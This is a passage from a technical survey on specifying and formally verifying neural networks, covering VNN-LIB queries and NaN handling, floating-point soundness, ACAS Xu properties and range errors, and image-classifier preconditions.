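Each version of the ONNX operators then needs its own network theory. If ONNX adds a number type, somebody updates the theory without changing VNN-LIB.

The third item on the list matters for division by zero because it treats a model as a function that returns tensors. The theory for the int8 version of H must therefore give H(0) a value. If int8 represents the 256 whole numbers from −128 to 127, the value has to be one of them, although ONNX Runtime now returns an error. The theory could instead add a special "error" value to the set and define comparisons for it. Both approaches are forms of totalisation. Roy and colleagues leave the choice to whoever writes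 the theory, and ONNX's page for division gives no guidance on it.

### A query for H

Leaving out the opening line with the version number, a query about H looks like this:

```
(declare-network H
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 60.0))
(assert (<  Y[0] 1.0))
```

The declarations give X and Y a number type and a shape, here a list with one entry. As in Vehicle, an index outside the declared shape, such as X[1], is a type error. VNN-LIB uses type restriction for indices, even though it treats the network as a total function.

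The type rules also forbid comparing a float16 with a float32 or using 0.5 as an int32. Even "0.0 ≤ 1.0" is a type error, because it contains no variable that determines the type.

Queries can use addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, so a query cannot itself introduce a division by zero. To constrain a ratio, an engineer must multiply out the denominator or, as in H, put the division into the network.

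The query is satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true. For the input 20, the network theory's function for H gives Y = 2, which makes the first two assertions true and the third false, so 20 is not a counterexample. If there is no counterexample, the query is unsatisfiable, and the engineer concludes that H recommends at least one second at every speed from 0 to 60.

### How a NaN passes the check

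The query about H is unsatisfiable, although H returns NaN for a stationary car. This conclusion follows from the definitions in Roy and colleagues' paper if we also assume that the network theory for float32 follows IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point numbers. Roy and colleagues do not draw it themselves. They leave comparisons to the theory so that floating-point comparisons behave correctly.

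Under IEEE 754, the comparisons <, ≤, >, ≥ and = are all false if either side is NaN. Only ≠ is true. For the input 0:

1. H computes 0/0, so Y is NaN.
2. The assertions 0 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ 60 are true.
3. The assertion NaN < 1 is false, so 0 is not a counterexample.

At every other speed in the range, Y is 2, and 2 < 1 is also false, so no input satisfies the query. A verifier that follows the definitions must therefore report no violation.

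The same thing happens with any condition of the form "unsafe if the output is at most c". Arithmetic doesn't help, because NaN + 1 and NaN × 0 are both NaN. Combining conditions doesn't help either, because VNN-LIB combines them with "and" and "or", neither of which can make a true formula out of false ones.

The partial network K led to the same problem in logics where atomic formulas with undefined terms are false. An engineer could avoid it there by writing the violation with "not". But VNN-LIB has no "not", so the engineer has to write Y < 1 instead of "not (Y ≥ 1)".

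Classifiers have the same weakness. To check local robustness around a photograph of a dog, an engineer typically searches for a nearby image on which some other label scores at least as high as "dog". If every score is NaN, all those comparisons are false and the verifier reports that the classifier is robust.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, which checks that the standard's syntax, types and semantics fit together. This check is valuable, but it cannot detect when a well-formed query specifies the wrong property.

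How often this matters depends on the network. The following-gap network contains no division. In float32, it returns NaN only at speeds above about 1.7 × 10³⁸ m/s, where both of its terms overflow to infinity and it subtracts one from the other. Networks that divide their inputs by the spread are more at risk of this problem, because the spread can be 0.

### A query that finds the NaN

NaN is the only floating-point value that differs from itself, and VNN-LIB allows the comparison ≠. The engineer can therefore keep the two assertions about the speed and replace the third with

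```
(assert (!= Y[0] Y[0]))
```

This second query is satisfiable if H returns NaN for at least one input from 0 to 60 m/s. The input 0 satisfies it, so a verifier that handles floating-point numbers correctly should report 0 as a counterexample. If both queries are unsatisfiable, H always returns either a number that is at least 1 or positive infinity.

Adding the new line to the original query as a fourth assertion would be a mistake. An input has to satisfy all the assertions together, and no Y is both less than 1 and NaN. To check both conditions at once, the engineer must join them with "or":

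```
(assert (or (< Y[0] 1.0) (!= Y[0] Y[0])))
```

Infinity needs its own condition. If the network recommended a minimum gap of 2 metres for a stationary car, the division 2/0 would give infinity. Infinity meets the requirement because it is at least 1, and it equals itself. Adding "(> Y[0] 10.0)" to the "or" would catch it, along with any other absurdly long recommendation.

The engineer can also look for the cause. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can name an intermediate result in the network with a "declare-hidden" line. If a network divides by a spread it has computed, the engineer can declare that spread as D and assert D[0] = 0. The verifier then searches for an input on which the network divides by zero. This is close to proving the precondition b ≠ 0 in a Why3 contract, and it works for integers too, provided the network theory gives the model some value on such an input.

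### Permission to reason about real numbers

The query for a NaN works only if the verifier models floating-point arithmetic. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, where every Y equals itself. Such a verifier could simplify Y ≠ Y to "false" and report that H never returns NaN.

Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers from the standard, so VNN-LIB 2.0 includes a type called "real". If the engineer replaces float32 with real in the query about H, the verifier may treat H as a function on the real numbers, although the car's computer will use floating-point numbers. By choosing this type, the engineer acknowledges that rounding may make the answer wrong for the running program. A query that uses real must use it for every input and output.

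The definition reuses the idea of a network theory. The only number type is real, comparisons and arithmetic have their usual mathematical meaning, and the models are the same ONNX files. The definition adds only a function that interprets each file as a function on real numbers.

Under this interpretation, someone still has to choose a value for H at 0 m/s, because the real numbers contain no NaN. Setting 0/0 to 0, as Lean does, makes Y < 1 true there, so the verifier finds a violation. Simplifying 2v/v to 2 first makes H(0) equal 2, so there is no violation. The standard allows both. The "real" type tells anyone who reads the query that it uses an approximation, but readers can easily assume that this affects only the last few decimal places, when at 0 m/s it can change the verdict.

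### Verified networks and running networks

Rounding can also change a verdict completely, even without a division. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two claims that people make about verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if it never wrongly approves the network as a function on real numbers. It is practically sound if it never wrongly approves the program that runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic does not help either, because the running program still rounds. (Cordeiro and colleagues call the same problem the implementation gap.)

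One of their examples is the calculation

s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

The exact answer is 1. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so s is 0. An attacker can use s as a switch. Take the following-gap network N and define

B(v) = ReLU(N(v) − 1000(1 − s)).

In exact arithmetic, 1 − s is 0, so B agrees with N at every speed from 10 to 30 m/s, and a verifier that works over the real numbers will prove that the gap is always long enough. In float32, 1 − s is 1, and the network subtracts 1000 metres from every gap. ReLU turns the negative result into 0, so the system recommends a gap of 0 metres.

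Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches of this kind, triggered by the precision or order of the calculations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These results show how far the behavior of a deliberately constructed network can depart from what was proved about it, but not how often this happens with ordinary trained networks.

A query with the type float32 would expose B, because a correct network theory for float32 gives s the value 0. The order of the calculations is harder to handle. In float32, adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, but adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 1. Programs that spread a long sum over many processors may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore describe a running network by the set of all outputs it might return for an input, and require every output in that set to be safe.

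VNN-LIB 2.0 assigns each output of a model a single function, so each input gives a single value for that output. A network theory can describe one order of addition exactly, but a proof based on it does not cover a computer that adds in a different order.

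## ACAS Xu: an aircraft controller with declared input ranges

A VNN-LIB query is only as good as its precondition, which someone has to write. The published input ranges are inconsistent even for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its preconditions should be easy to write, because every input is a physical quantity with a declared minimum and maximum, and verification researchers have used the same networks as a benchmark for years. One tutorial also reports a violation at an input that its own precondition excludes.

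### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu compares the position and speed of its own aircraft with those of a nearby one, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

The designers first stored precomputed advisories in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a size that is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

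The system uses two of its seven measurements to select a network. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the other is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Network N₁,₇, for instance, is for the first advisory (clear of conflict) and the seventh time (60 seconds). The selected network takes the other five measurements as input and returns a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

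| Input | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | −π to π |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The largest distance is about ten nautical miles.

The networks imitate a table, so every point on the table's grid has an intended answer. This is rare for a learned model, and it lets engineers check the network against something other than more data. Katz and colleagues found an input at which one network disagreed with the table, and planned to retrain that network. They also note that the networks sometimes outperform the table because their outputs vary continuously and the table's don't, so the table doesn't settle every question about the right answer.

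Even with the table, they wrote a requirement that was too strong. The second of the ten properties they checked was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks. They later decided that these failures were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

### Property 3 in Vehicle

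Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network should not advise "clear of conflict". The Vehicle tutorial writes it like this:

```
property3 = forall x .
  validInput x and directlyAhead x and movingTowards x =>
  not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)
```

The first conjunct, validInput, holds when each of the five inputs lies between its declared minimum and maximum:

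```
validInput x = forall i .
  minimumInputValues ! i <= x ! i <= maximumInputValues ! i
```

The other two conditions describe the encounter. directlyAhead requires a distance from 1,500 to 1,800 and an angle from −0.06 to 0.06 radians, which puts the intruder within 3.5 degrees of straight ahead. movingTowards requires an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians, an own speed of at least 980 and an intruder speed of at least 960. At a heading of π, the two aircraft would fly in exactly opposite directions.

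All three bounds in movingTowards are lower bounds, so the upper bounds have to come from validInput. Without it, the property would also cover an aircraft flying at 10,000 feet per second, and a verifier could return that as a counterexample.

The lower bound of 3.10 on the heading also excludes an intruder with a heading of −3.12, which is approaching almost exactly head-on but from slightly the other side. Property 3 therefore covers only about half of the head-on encounters that its English description suggests. This gap comes from the original paper, and Vehicle reproduces it.

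Vehicle and CAISAR treat ties differently in the conclusion of property 3. Vehicle's minimalScore requires a score strictly below all the others, so a tie for the lowest score satisfies the property. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* uses "less than or equal to" instead, so a tie violates it. If the program on the aircraft breaks ties by taking the first advisory in the list, which is "clear of conflict", CAISAR's version matches its behaviour.

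CAISAR also has a predicate called valid_input, but it combines the declared ranges with the conditions of the particular property, so it differs between property 1 and property 3. Its bounds are in the network's scaled units, so a lower bound of 980 feet per second on the aircraft's own speed becomes 0.3. A reader of the file can't easily tell which bounds describe the network's domain and which describe a head-on encounter.

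### One list of numbers with two uses

The scaled units come from the way engineers trained the networks. They subtracted a mean from each input and divided by a range, so that the network receives

(x − mean)/divisor.

The ACAS Xu networks originally came in a text format called NNet. According to *NNet*, the documentation of that format, a file contains separate lines for the minimum and maximum inputs seen in training, and for the means and divisors used in scaling. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide for users of MATLAB, lists the values. Vehicle's tutorial agrees with it on the means and on both angles (apart from rounding π) and on the intruder's speed, but differs on the other two inputs:

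| | Distance | Own speed |
|---|---|---|
| Range in MathWorks' guide | 0 to 60,760 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Range in Vehicle's tutorial | 0 to 60,261 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Divisor in MathWorks' guide | 60,261 | 1,100 |
| Divisor in Vehicle's tutorial | 60,261 | 1,200 |

Vehicle's tutorial computes each divisor by subtracting the minimum from the maximum, so the same two lists determine both the domain and the scaling. For distance, the scaling is correct but the domain is 499 feet too short. For own speed, the minimum of 0 makes both the scaling and the domain wrong.

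The missing 499 feet do not affect property 3, which is about much shorter distances, but the speed error does. A speed of 980 feet per second should be scaled to (980 − 650)/1,100 = 0.3, which is CAISAR's figure, but the tutorial scales it to (980 − 650)/1,200 = 0.275. For a network with the usual scaling, 0.275 means 952.5 feet per second. At the top of the range, 1,200 becomes about 1,154. A proof of property 3 from the tutorial's file would therefore not cover aircraft flying faster than about 1,154 feet per second. Changing the minimum speed from 0 to 100 would fix this.

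The tutorial's comments also give distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, where Katz and colleagues use feet. The verifier ignores comments, but an engineer who believed them would connect the wrong sensor. (980 metres per second is nearly three times the speed of sound.)

According to the NNet documentation, inputs are scaled so that the training data has a range of exactly 1, which means the divisor should equal the largest training value minus the smallest. The divisor for own speed fits this rule, since 1,200 − 100 = 1,100. The divisor for distance fits only if the closest intruder in the training data was 499 feet away, although the declared minimum is 0. If so, distances below 499 feet are inside the declared range but outside the training data. Property 5, which Katz and colleagues proved, covers only such distances. It requires a strong right turn when an intruder 250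 to 400 feet away approaches from the left.

In the terms of the first section, such inputs are specified and computed but not supported by the training data. A proof that covers all of them removes most of the worry about this lack of support, provided the requirement is the right one, because the network meets the requirement whatever the training data contained.

### Distances beyond 60,760 feet

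The NNet documentation describes the minimum and maximum values as a way to keep inputs within the expected range. An evaluation program that uses them this way clamps its inputs, which is a form of totalisation. The deployed function then differs from the network alone outside the declared ranges, and a verifier given only the network's layers will analyse the network without the clamping.

MathWorks' guide includes ready-made encounters for trying out the networks, and one of them starts outside the declared input range. The intruder approaches from the right, and the aircraft start 87,472 feet apart, although the guide gives 60,760 feet as the maximum. The guide's code passes the distance to the network without a range check.

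| Program | Response at 87,472 feet |
|---|---|
| Bare network | computes scores for 87,472 feet |
| Network with clamped inputs | computes scores for 60,760 feet |
| Rule that switches the networks off beyond 60,760 feet | "clear of conflict" |

The three programs agree at every input within the declared ranges, so a proof restricted to those ranges applies to all of them. Katz and colleagues mostly stayed within the ranges, but their property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, which extends 1,240 feet past the declared maximum of 60,760. The property requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, and they proved it for N₁,₁. A clamping program never runs the network on those last 1,240 feet. The property still holds for that program, because it replaces those distances with 60,760, which the proof also covers. But if a property covered only distances from 61,000 to 62,000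 feet, a verifier could prove it for the bare network even though the clamping program violated it at every point.

### The counterexample for network N₁,₇

When Vehicle's tutorial runs property 3 on N₁,₇ with the verifier Marabou, it reports a counterexample:

| Input | Reported value | Bound in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,799.989 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder | 0.05695 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
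| Intruder's heading | 3.09999732 | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed | 980 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 | at least 960 |

The heading is too small by about 0.0000027 radians. At this input movingTowards is false, so property 3 is true whatever the network returns, and the reported violation is not a real one. The cause is probably rounding or a small tolerance in the verifier, since the difference is only about 0.0000004 in the network's scaled units. There may well be a real violation at a nearby input. To check, a user can evaluate the property again at the reported input and, if the precondition fails, run the verifier with a slightly higher bound, such as 3.1001.

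The discrepancy is larger for the aircraft's own speed. Because of the scaling error, the network received the input value that corresponds to 952.5 feet per second, which is 27.5 feet per second below the property's lower bound.

But even a real violation would not have revealed a fault, because Katz and colleagues never required property 3 of this network. They tested it on 42 networks and exempted N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉, in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. The likely reason is simple arithmetic. Two aircraft closing at 980 + 960 = 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so they will have passed each other almost a minute before they reach the same altitude. "Clear of conflict" is sensible advice. (Altitude can't be the whole reason, because the paper does require property 3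 of N₂,₇, which also has 60 seconds left. There the previous advisory was a weak left turn, and the networks' bias towards repeating it may be what keeps "clear of conflict" from winning.)

Time until loss of vertical separation isn't one of the network's five inputs, so property 3 has no variable for it. The user sets that part of the precondition by choosing a network file. It is easy to pick the wrong file on the command line, and Vehicle's type checker and range conditions can't detect this mistake. MathWorks describes the file names as giving the time index first and the previous-advisory index second, but the example in its next sentence reverses the order.

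CAISAR's tutorial uses the verifier nnenum to prove property 3 for two of the 42 networks, N₁,₁ and N₂,₇. Katz and colleagues had proved it for all 42, but they caution that their solver uses floating-point arithmetic and so doesn't guarantee soundness.

### When no input satisfies the precondition

A wrong range can also make a property too easy to prove. Suppose an engineer reads the comments in Vehicle's tutorial and converts the maximum values in validInput from feet to metres, but leaves movingTowards as it is. The maximum speed becomes 366, while movingTowards still requires a speed of at least 980. No input can satisfy both, so the property holds whatever the network does.

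A verifier will now report that property 3 holds for N₁,₇. The property would also hold for a network that returned "clear of conflict" for every input, because a claim about all inputs of a certain kind is vacuously true when no such inputs exist. The verifier's report is correct, but it looks the same as a report that the property holds for a non-empty set of inputs.

The usual protection is to ask the verifier for any input that satisfies the precondition. In VNN-LIB, the engineer keeps the assertions about the inputs, removes those about the outputs and expects the answer "satisfiable". In Vehicle the corresponding claim is

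exists x . validInput x and directlyAhead x and movingTowards x.

When the ranges are simple, there is little reason to skip the check, because it takes almost no computation to compare each lower bound with the matching upper bound.

However, it catches only preconditions that no input satisfies. It misses the tutorial's scaling error because many inputs satisfy that precondition, even though they are the wrong ones. To find the error, an engineer has to trace the values from a specific encounter into the network. For example, an own speed of 1,000 should be scaled to 0.318, but the tutorial's file scales it to 0.292.

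The check also misses mistakes in the output condition. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. One common version of the networks returns scaled scores, for which CAISAR correctly uses a threshold of about 3.99. An engineer who forgot to convert the threshold and wrote 1,500 would allow original scores of up to about 561,000. The proof would then be worthless, even though the precondition was satisfiable. The engineer could catch the mistake by running the same specification on a deliberately bad network that always gives "clear of conflict" a score of 2,000 in the original units, because that network would wrongly pass.

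### Collisions with every input in range

All of these properties concern a single run of a single network. The aircraft receives a new advisory every second, turns, and so changes the inputs to the next run. Bak and Tran (2022) analyse this whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They generously assume that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

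They also have to decide what the system does when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In their model, it commands "clear of conflict" without running a network, and every encounter starts beyond that distance. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks see only finitely many different inputs.
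2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups (1,267,200 of them in the first attempt).
3. For each group, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see which of those positions really lead to the required advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

If the search reaches that distance, it has found a possible path to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the path without rounding to see if the original system collides too. It did, and they usually found the collision within a minute of starting the search.

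One of these collisions is partly caused by the declared range. The intruder starts beyond the 60,760-foot limit, and the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding an advisory that forbids turning. A check for inputs outside the range would not help, because the networks handle every input they receive as intended but receive the first one too late.

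Another collision happens well inside the range. The intruder is catching up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the network steers it back into that path. In a third case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, straight behind, but the network receives them as −0.5 and 0.5, the opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a strong candidate for the cause.

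Both −π and π are legitimate inputs, so a precondition can't exclude the jump between them, but a specification could require the same advisory at both when the other inputs are equal. Checking this means comparing two runs of the network, so the verifier has to analyse two copies side by side. Katz and colleagues did this for a similar property, global robustness, but only for small networks.

Bak and Tran did prove safety in one case. Under their assumptions, an aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second never collides if it uses the version of the system that rounds its inputs. The proof doesn't cover the original system, which doesn't round. They suggest that designers could add rounding to it, which would make it behave like a large lookup table again.

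Random testing is a poor substitute for this search. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number an earlier evaluation used. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference closed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. In 150 million simulations of the second kind, the fastest aircraft in a collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

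### Aviation guidance on operating domains

MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* calls the five declared ranges the "ODD" (operational design domain). A full ODD for ACAS Xu would also have to include conditions that ranges on the five inputs can't express, such as how sharply an intruder may turn or how late a pilot may respond.

The ranges are still worth monitoring in flight. Five pairs of comparisons are enough, and the result could go into a validity flag like that of the helicopter weight estimator. The monitor would catch the encounter at 87,472 feet. It would stay silent while the network steered the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and it would accept most distances in metres. (For camera images no such list of comparisons exists, so engineers often train the monitor as well.)

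Official guidance on certifying learned components is still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper with guidance for what it calls Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning applications. An industry standard is also being prepared, named ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working in this field since 2019. EUROCAE (2026) describes the planned standard as the first international one to set out industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

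ED-324 has not been published yet. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August and September 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from that August gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases, which was planned for the second quarter of 2026 in the slides, has moved to June 2027.

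## Image classifiers: input sets that no formula describes

The published ranges for ACAS Xu contain mistakes, but valid inputs are much harder to write down for an image classifier. The usual test case is MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A sample Vehicle specification that Cordeiro and colleagues reproduce requires only that every pixel lie in this range, which admits any pattern of static. Narrower ranges don't help much. Suppose one image of the digit 1 is a white line, 20 pixels high and one pixel wide, in column 10, and another is the same line in column 14. Ranges that admit both images must allow each of those 40 pixels to be black or white independently of the others. They therefore admit 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) black-and-white patterns, including a completely black image. Ranges wide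 enough to admit a few thousand differently written digits would exclude almost nothing in the middle of the picture.

### The data manifold

The images that a person would read as digits are a tiny part of R⁷⁸⁴. A handwritten 1 can slant, thicken or shift sideways, and each of these changes alters many pixels together. If twelve quantities like slant and thickness were enough to describe every possible 1, the images of 1s would form a curved twelve-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, hence the term "data manifold". People who write specifications use the term more loosely, for whatever inputs the network will receive in use.

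In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) treat a trained network as approximating a partial function defined only on the data distribution. They say the network's behaviour on any other input "should be considered as undefined". This resembles K, the partial version of the following-gap network, but a formula, 10 ≤ v ≤ 30, defined K's domain, and nobody has such a formula for images of digits. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing one by hand would be no easier than programming the classifier by hand, which people train networks to avoid.

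Researchers therefore use substitutes for the manifold. If a substitute includes static as well as all the real images, a proof still covers the real images, but a counterexample may be static. If it leaves out some real images, the proof doesn't cover them. For a proof, a substitute that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, and the reverse is true for finding real faults.

### Small balls around training images

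The most common substitute, according to Cordeiro and colleagues in 2025, is the set of images that are very close to a training image:

there is a training image t with |xᵢ − tᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The postcondition then requires the network to output the label of t. The images within ε of t form a "ball" around t, although under this distance measure it is a box. Training sets can contain hundreds of millions of items, too many to list in a specification, so Vehicle and CAISAR let a specification refer to a data file.

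A ball of small radius ε around a training image contains few meaningless images, since a slightly noisy 1 is still a 1. However, these balls leave out nearly all other valid images. Geng and colleagues measured distances between MNIST images of the same digit and found that even the closest pairs were significantly more than 0.05 apart, which was the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. They report that 0% of test images lie in the balls around training images.

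One of their examples shows why a larger ε doesn't solve the problem. The training image closest to a particular test image of a 1 is 0.5294 away, so the ball around that training image would need a radius of at least 0.5294 to include the test image. But the network labels some images within 0.2 of the same training image as 0, 2 or 8, so no verifier can prove that it labels every image in the larger ball as a 1.

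No network can satisfy the specification when ε = 0.5. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is at most 0.5 away from any image. It therefore lies in the ball around every image of a 1 and every image of an 8, and the specification would require the network to give it both labels.

### Neuron activation patterns

Geng and colleagues proposed describing the inputs by what happens inside the network. They call a neuron (a node of the network that applies a ReLU) activated if its output is positive, and deactivated if its output is 0. A neural activation pattern consists of a set A of neurons that must be activated and a set D that must be deactivated, and it leaves the remaining neurons free. The precondition is

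on input x, every neuron in A is activated and every neuron in D is deactivated.

The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running the network on all training images of a 1. A neuron goes into A if at least a fraction δ of these images activate it, and into D if at most 1 − δ do. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that behave the same way on every training image of a 1. Lowering δ adds neurons that behave the same way on most of them, so fewer images match the pattern.

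| δ | Test images of a 1 that match the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match it (of 8,865) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every image that matches the pattern, anywhere in pixel space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, while balls cover 0%. With δ = 1, the pattern would cover 99%, but the claim is false because Marabou found matching images that the network labels differently.

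The paper's abstract gives the 84% as a figure for MNIST, but it applies only to the digit 1. The counts for all ten digits at δ = 0.99 add up to 78% of the test images, and the paper reports the proof over the whole pixel space only for the digit 1. Geng and colleagues proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1 they could construct images that match any two patterns.

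The method is weaker on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. No pattern exists for CIFAR10 at δ = 1. Geng and colleagues took seven photographs around which the network was known not to be robust, and combined the pattern with a ball of radius 0.12, ten times the smallest radius they tested. With δ = 0.9, Marabou verified three of the seven, each against only one wrong label.

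In the following-gap network N, every training speed activates the first ReLU but not the second. This pattern covers all speeds above 5 m/s and up to 30 m/s, so a verifier would find the fault at 8 m/s, which is outside the training range. It would miss the fault at 60 m/s, because that speed activates the second ReLU.

An image of static also matches the pattern for a 1 if it activates the right neurons, and the theorem then guarantees that the network labels it "1". Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the regions they verify contain what they call garbage images. They suggest that their pattern is, to some extent, a "machine-checkable definition of digit 1". But the theorem only connects the network's activations to its label. It doesn't show that matching images really are 1s. The evidence for that is the count in the table, where none of the 8,865 other digits matched.

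At δ = 1, eight did. Geng and colleagues show several such mismatches and argue that the labels are wrong, since a person would classify the images as the network does. They may be right about those images. But a pattern taken from the network can't show whether the network or the label is correct, because a network that had learned to confuse 7s with 1s would have patterns that reflect the same confusion.

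A later paper tries to make the patterns wider. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove neurons from a pattern one at a time and keep each removal if Marabou can still prove the result. They illustrate this on ACAS Xu, with the region of head-on encounters in which the right advisory is "weak left":

| Precondition | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
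| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern from all inputs in the region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing neurons | 32.43% |

Even then, two thirds of the region remains uncovered. For VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, researchers could only estimate which neurons matter, because formally verifying a network that large was still impractical.

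### Images that a generator can produce

A generative model is a network G that turns a short list z of random numbers into an image resembling its training images. Joining G to the front of a classifier N gives a combined network with z as its input. The verifier then checks

for all z in [−c, c]ᵈ, Q(N(G(z))),

where d is the length of the list and c limits each number in it. In terms of images, the precondition is "x = G(z) for some z in that range".

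Toledo and colleagues tested this on a classifier for pictures of clothing. One of their 20 requirements is that whenever "sneaker" gets the highest score, "sandal" must score higher than "shirt". The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* shows that the original precondition requires only that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that "sneaker" gets the highest score, so a verifier's counterexample may be static that the network classifies as a sneaker.

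They ran three verifiers and four falsifiers, which search for counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. They judged how realistic each counterexample was with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on clothing rebuilds clothing well and static badly. The median similarity between a counterexample and its rebuilt version was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it, on a standard scale where identical images score 1.

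They also tested DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. Its requirements limit how sharply the drone may turn when the predicted probability of a collision is low. They tried two kinds of generator, the rebuilding half of a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to fool a second network that tries to recognise fakes. One falsifier searched for violations of ten requirements, five times each:

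| Images searched | Violations found in 50 runs | Requirements violated | Similarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixel values | 50 | 10 of 10 | at most 0.11 |
| VAE's images | 28 | 6 of 10 | at least 0.42 |
| GAN's images | 9 | 2 of 10 | at least 0.42 |

Toledo and colleagues set no cutoff score between realistic and unrealistic images, so they don't say exactly how many counterexamples are out of distribution. But all 50 counterexamples found without a generator scored far below all 37 found with one, and the ones they print of those 50 look like random noise. This is strong evidence that an unrestricted search mostly returns images that no camera would produce.

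The evidence that the generators' images are realistic is weaker. The score comes from another learned model, and in the clothing test the generator's counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images. This suggests that images score higher partly because they are easy to reconstruct. Results also differ between the two generators. For at least four requirements, the falsifier found a violation among the VAE's images but none among the GAN's. The VAE may produce images that a drone would never see, the GAN may leave out images that a drone would see, or the falsifier may have missed violations among the GAN's images. Toledo and colleagues note that GANs have a reputation for sharp images but poor coverage, and VAEs for the opposite.

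With the generator in place, the verifier nnenum also proved 25 of the clothing problems, where no verifier had proved any before. The generator had only two inputs and one hidden layer of 24 neurons so that all the tools could run. The proofs therefore cover a two-dimensional surface of clothing pictures, and Toledo and colleagues leave open how faithfully such a surface represents real clothing.

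The right limit c also depends on how many numbers the generator takes. They used c = 3, and a normally distributed number lies between −3 and 3 with probability 99.7%. Two such numbers both lie in that range with probability 99.5%. But the drone's generators took 512 numbers, which would all lie in that range only about a quarter of the time. Choosing c = 3 there would leave out most of what the generator produces.

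Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, let the engineer choose the probability directly. Their generator F is a flow model, which means that it is invertible and every possible image comes from exactly one z. This makes it possible to compute how probable the model considers any image. The precondition is

x = F(z) for some z with |z₁| + ... + |z_d| ≤ r(q).

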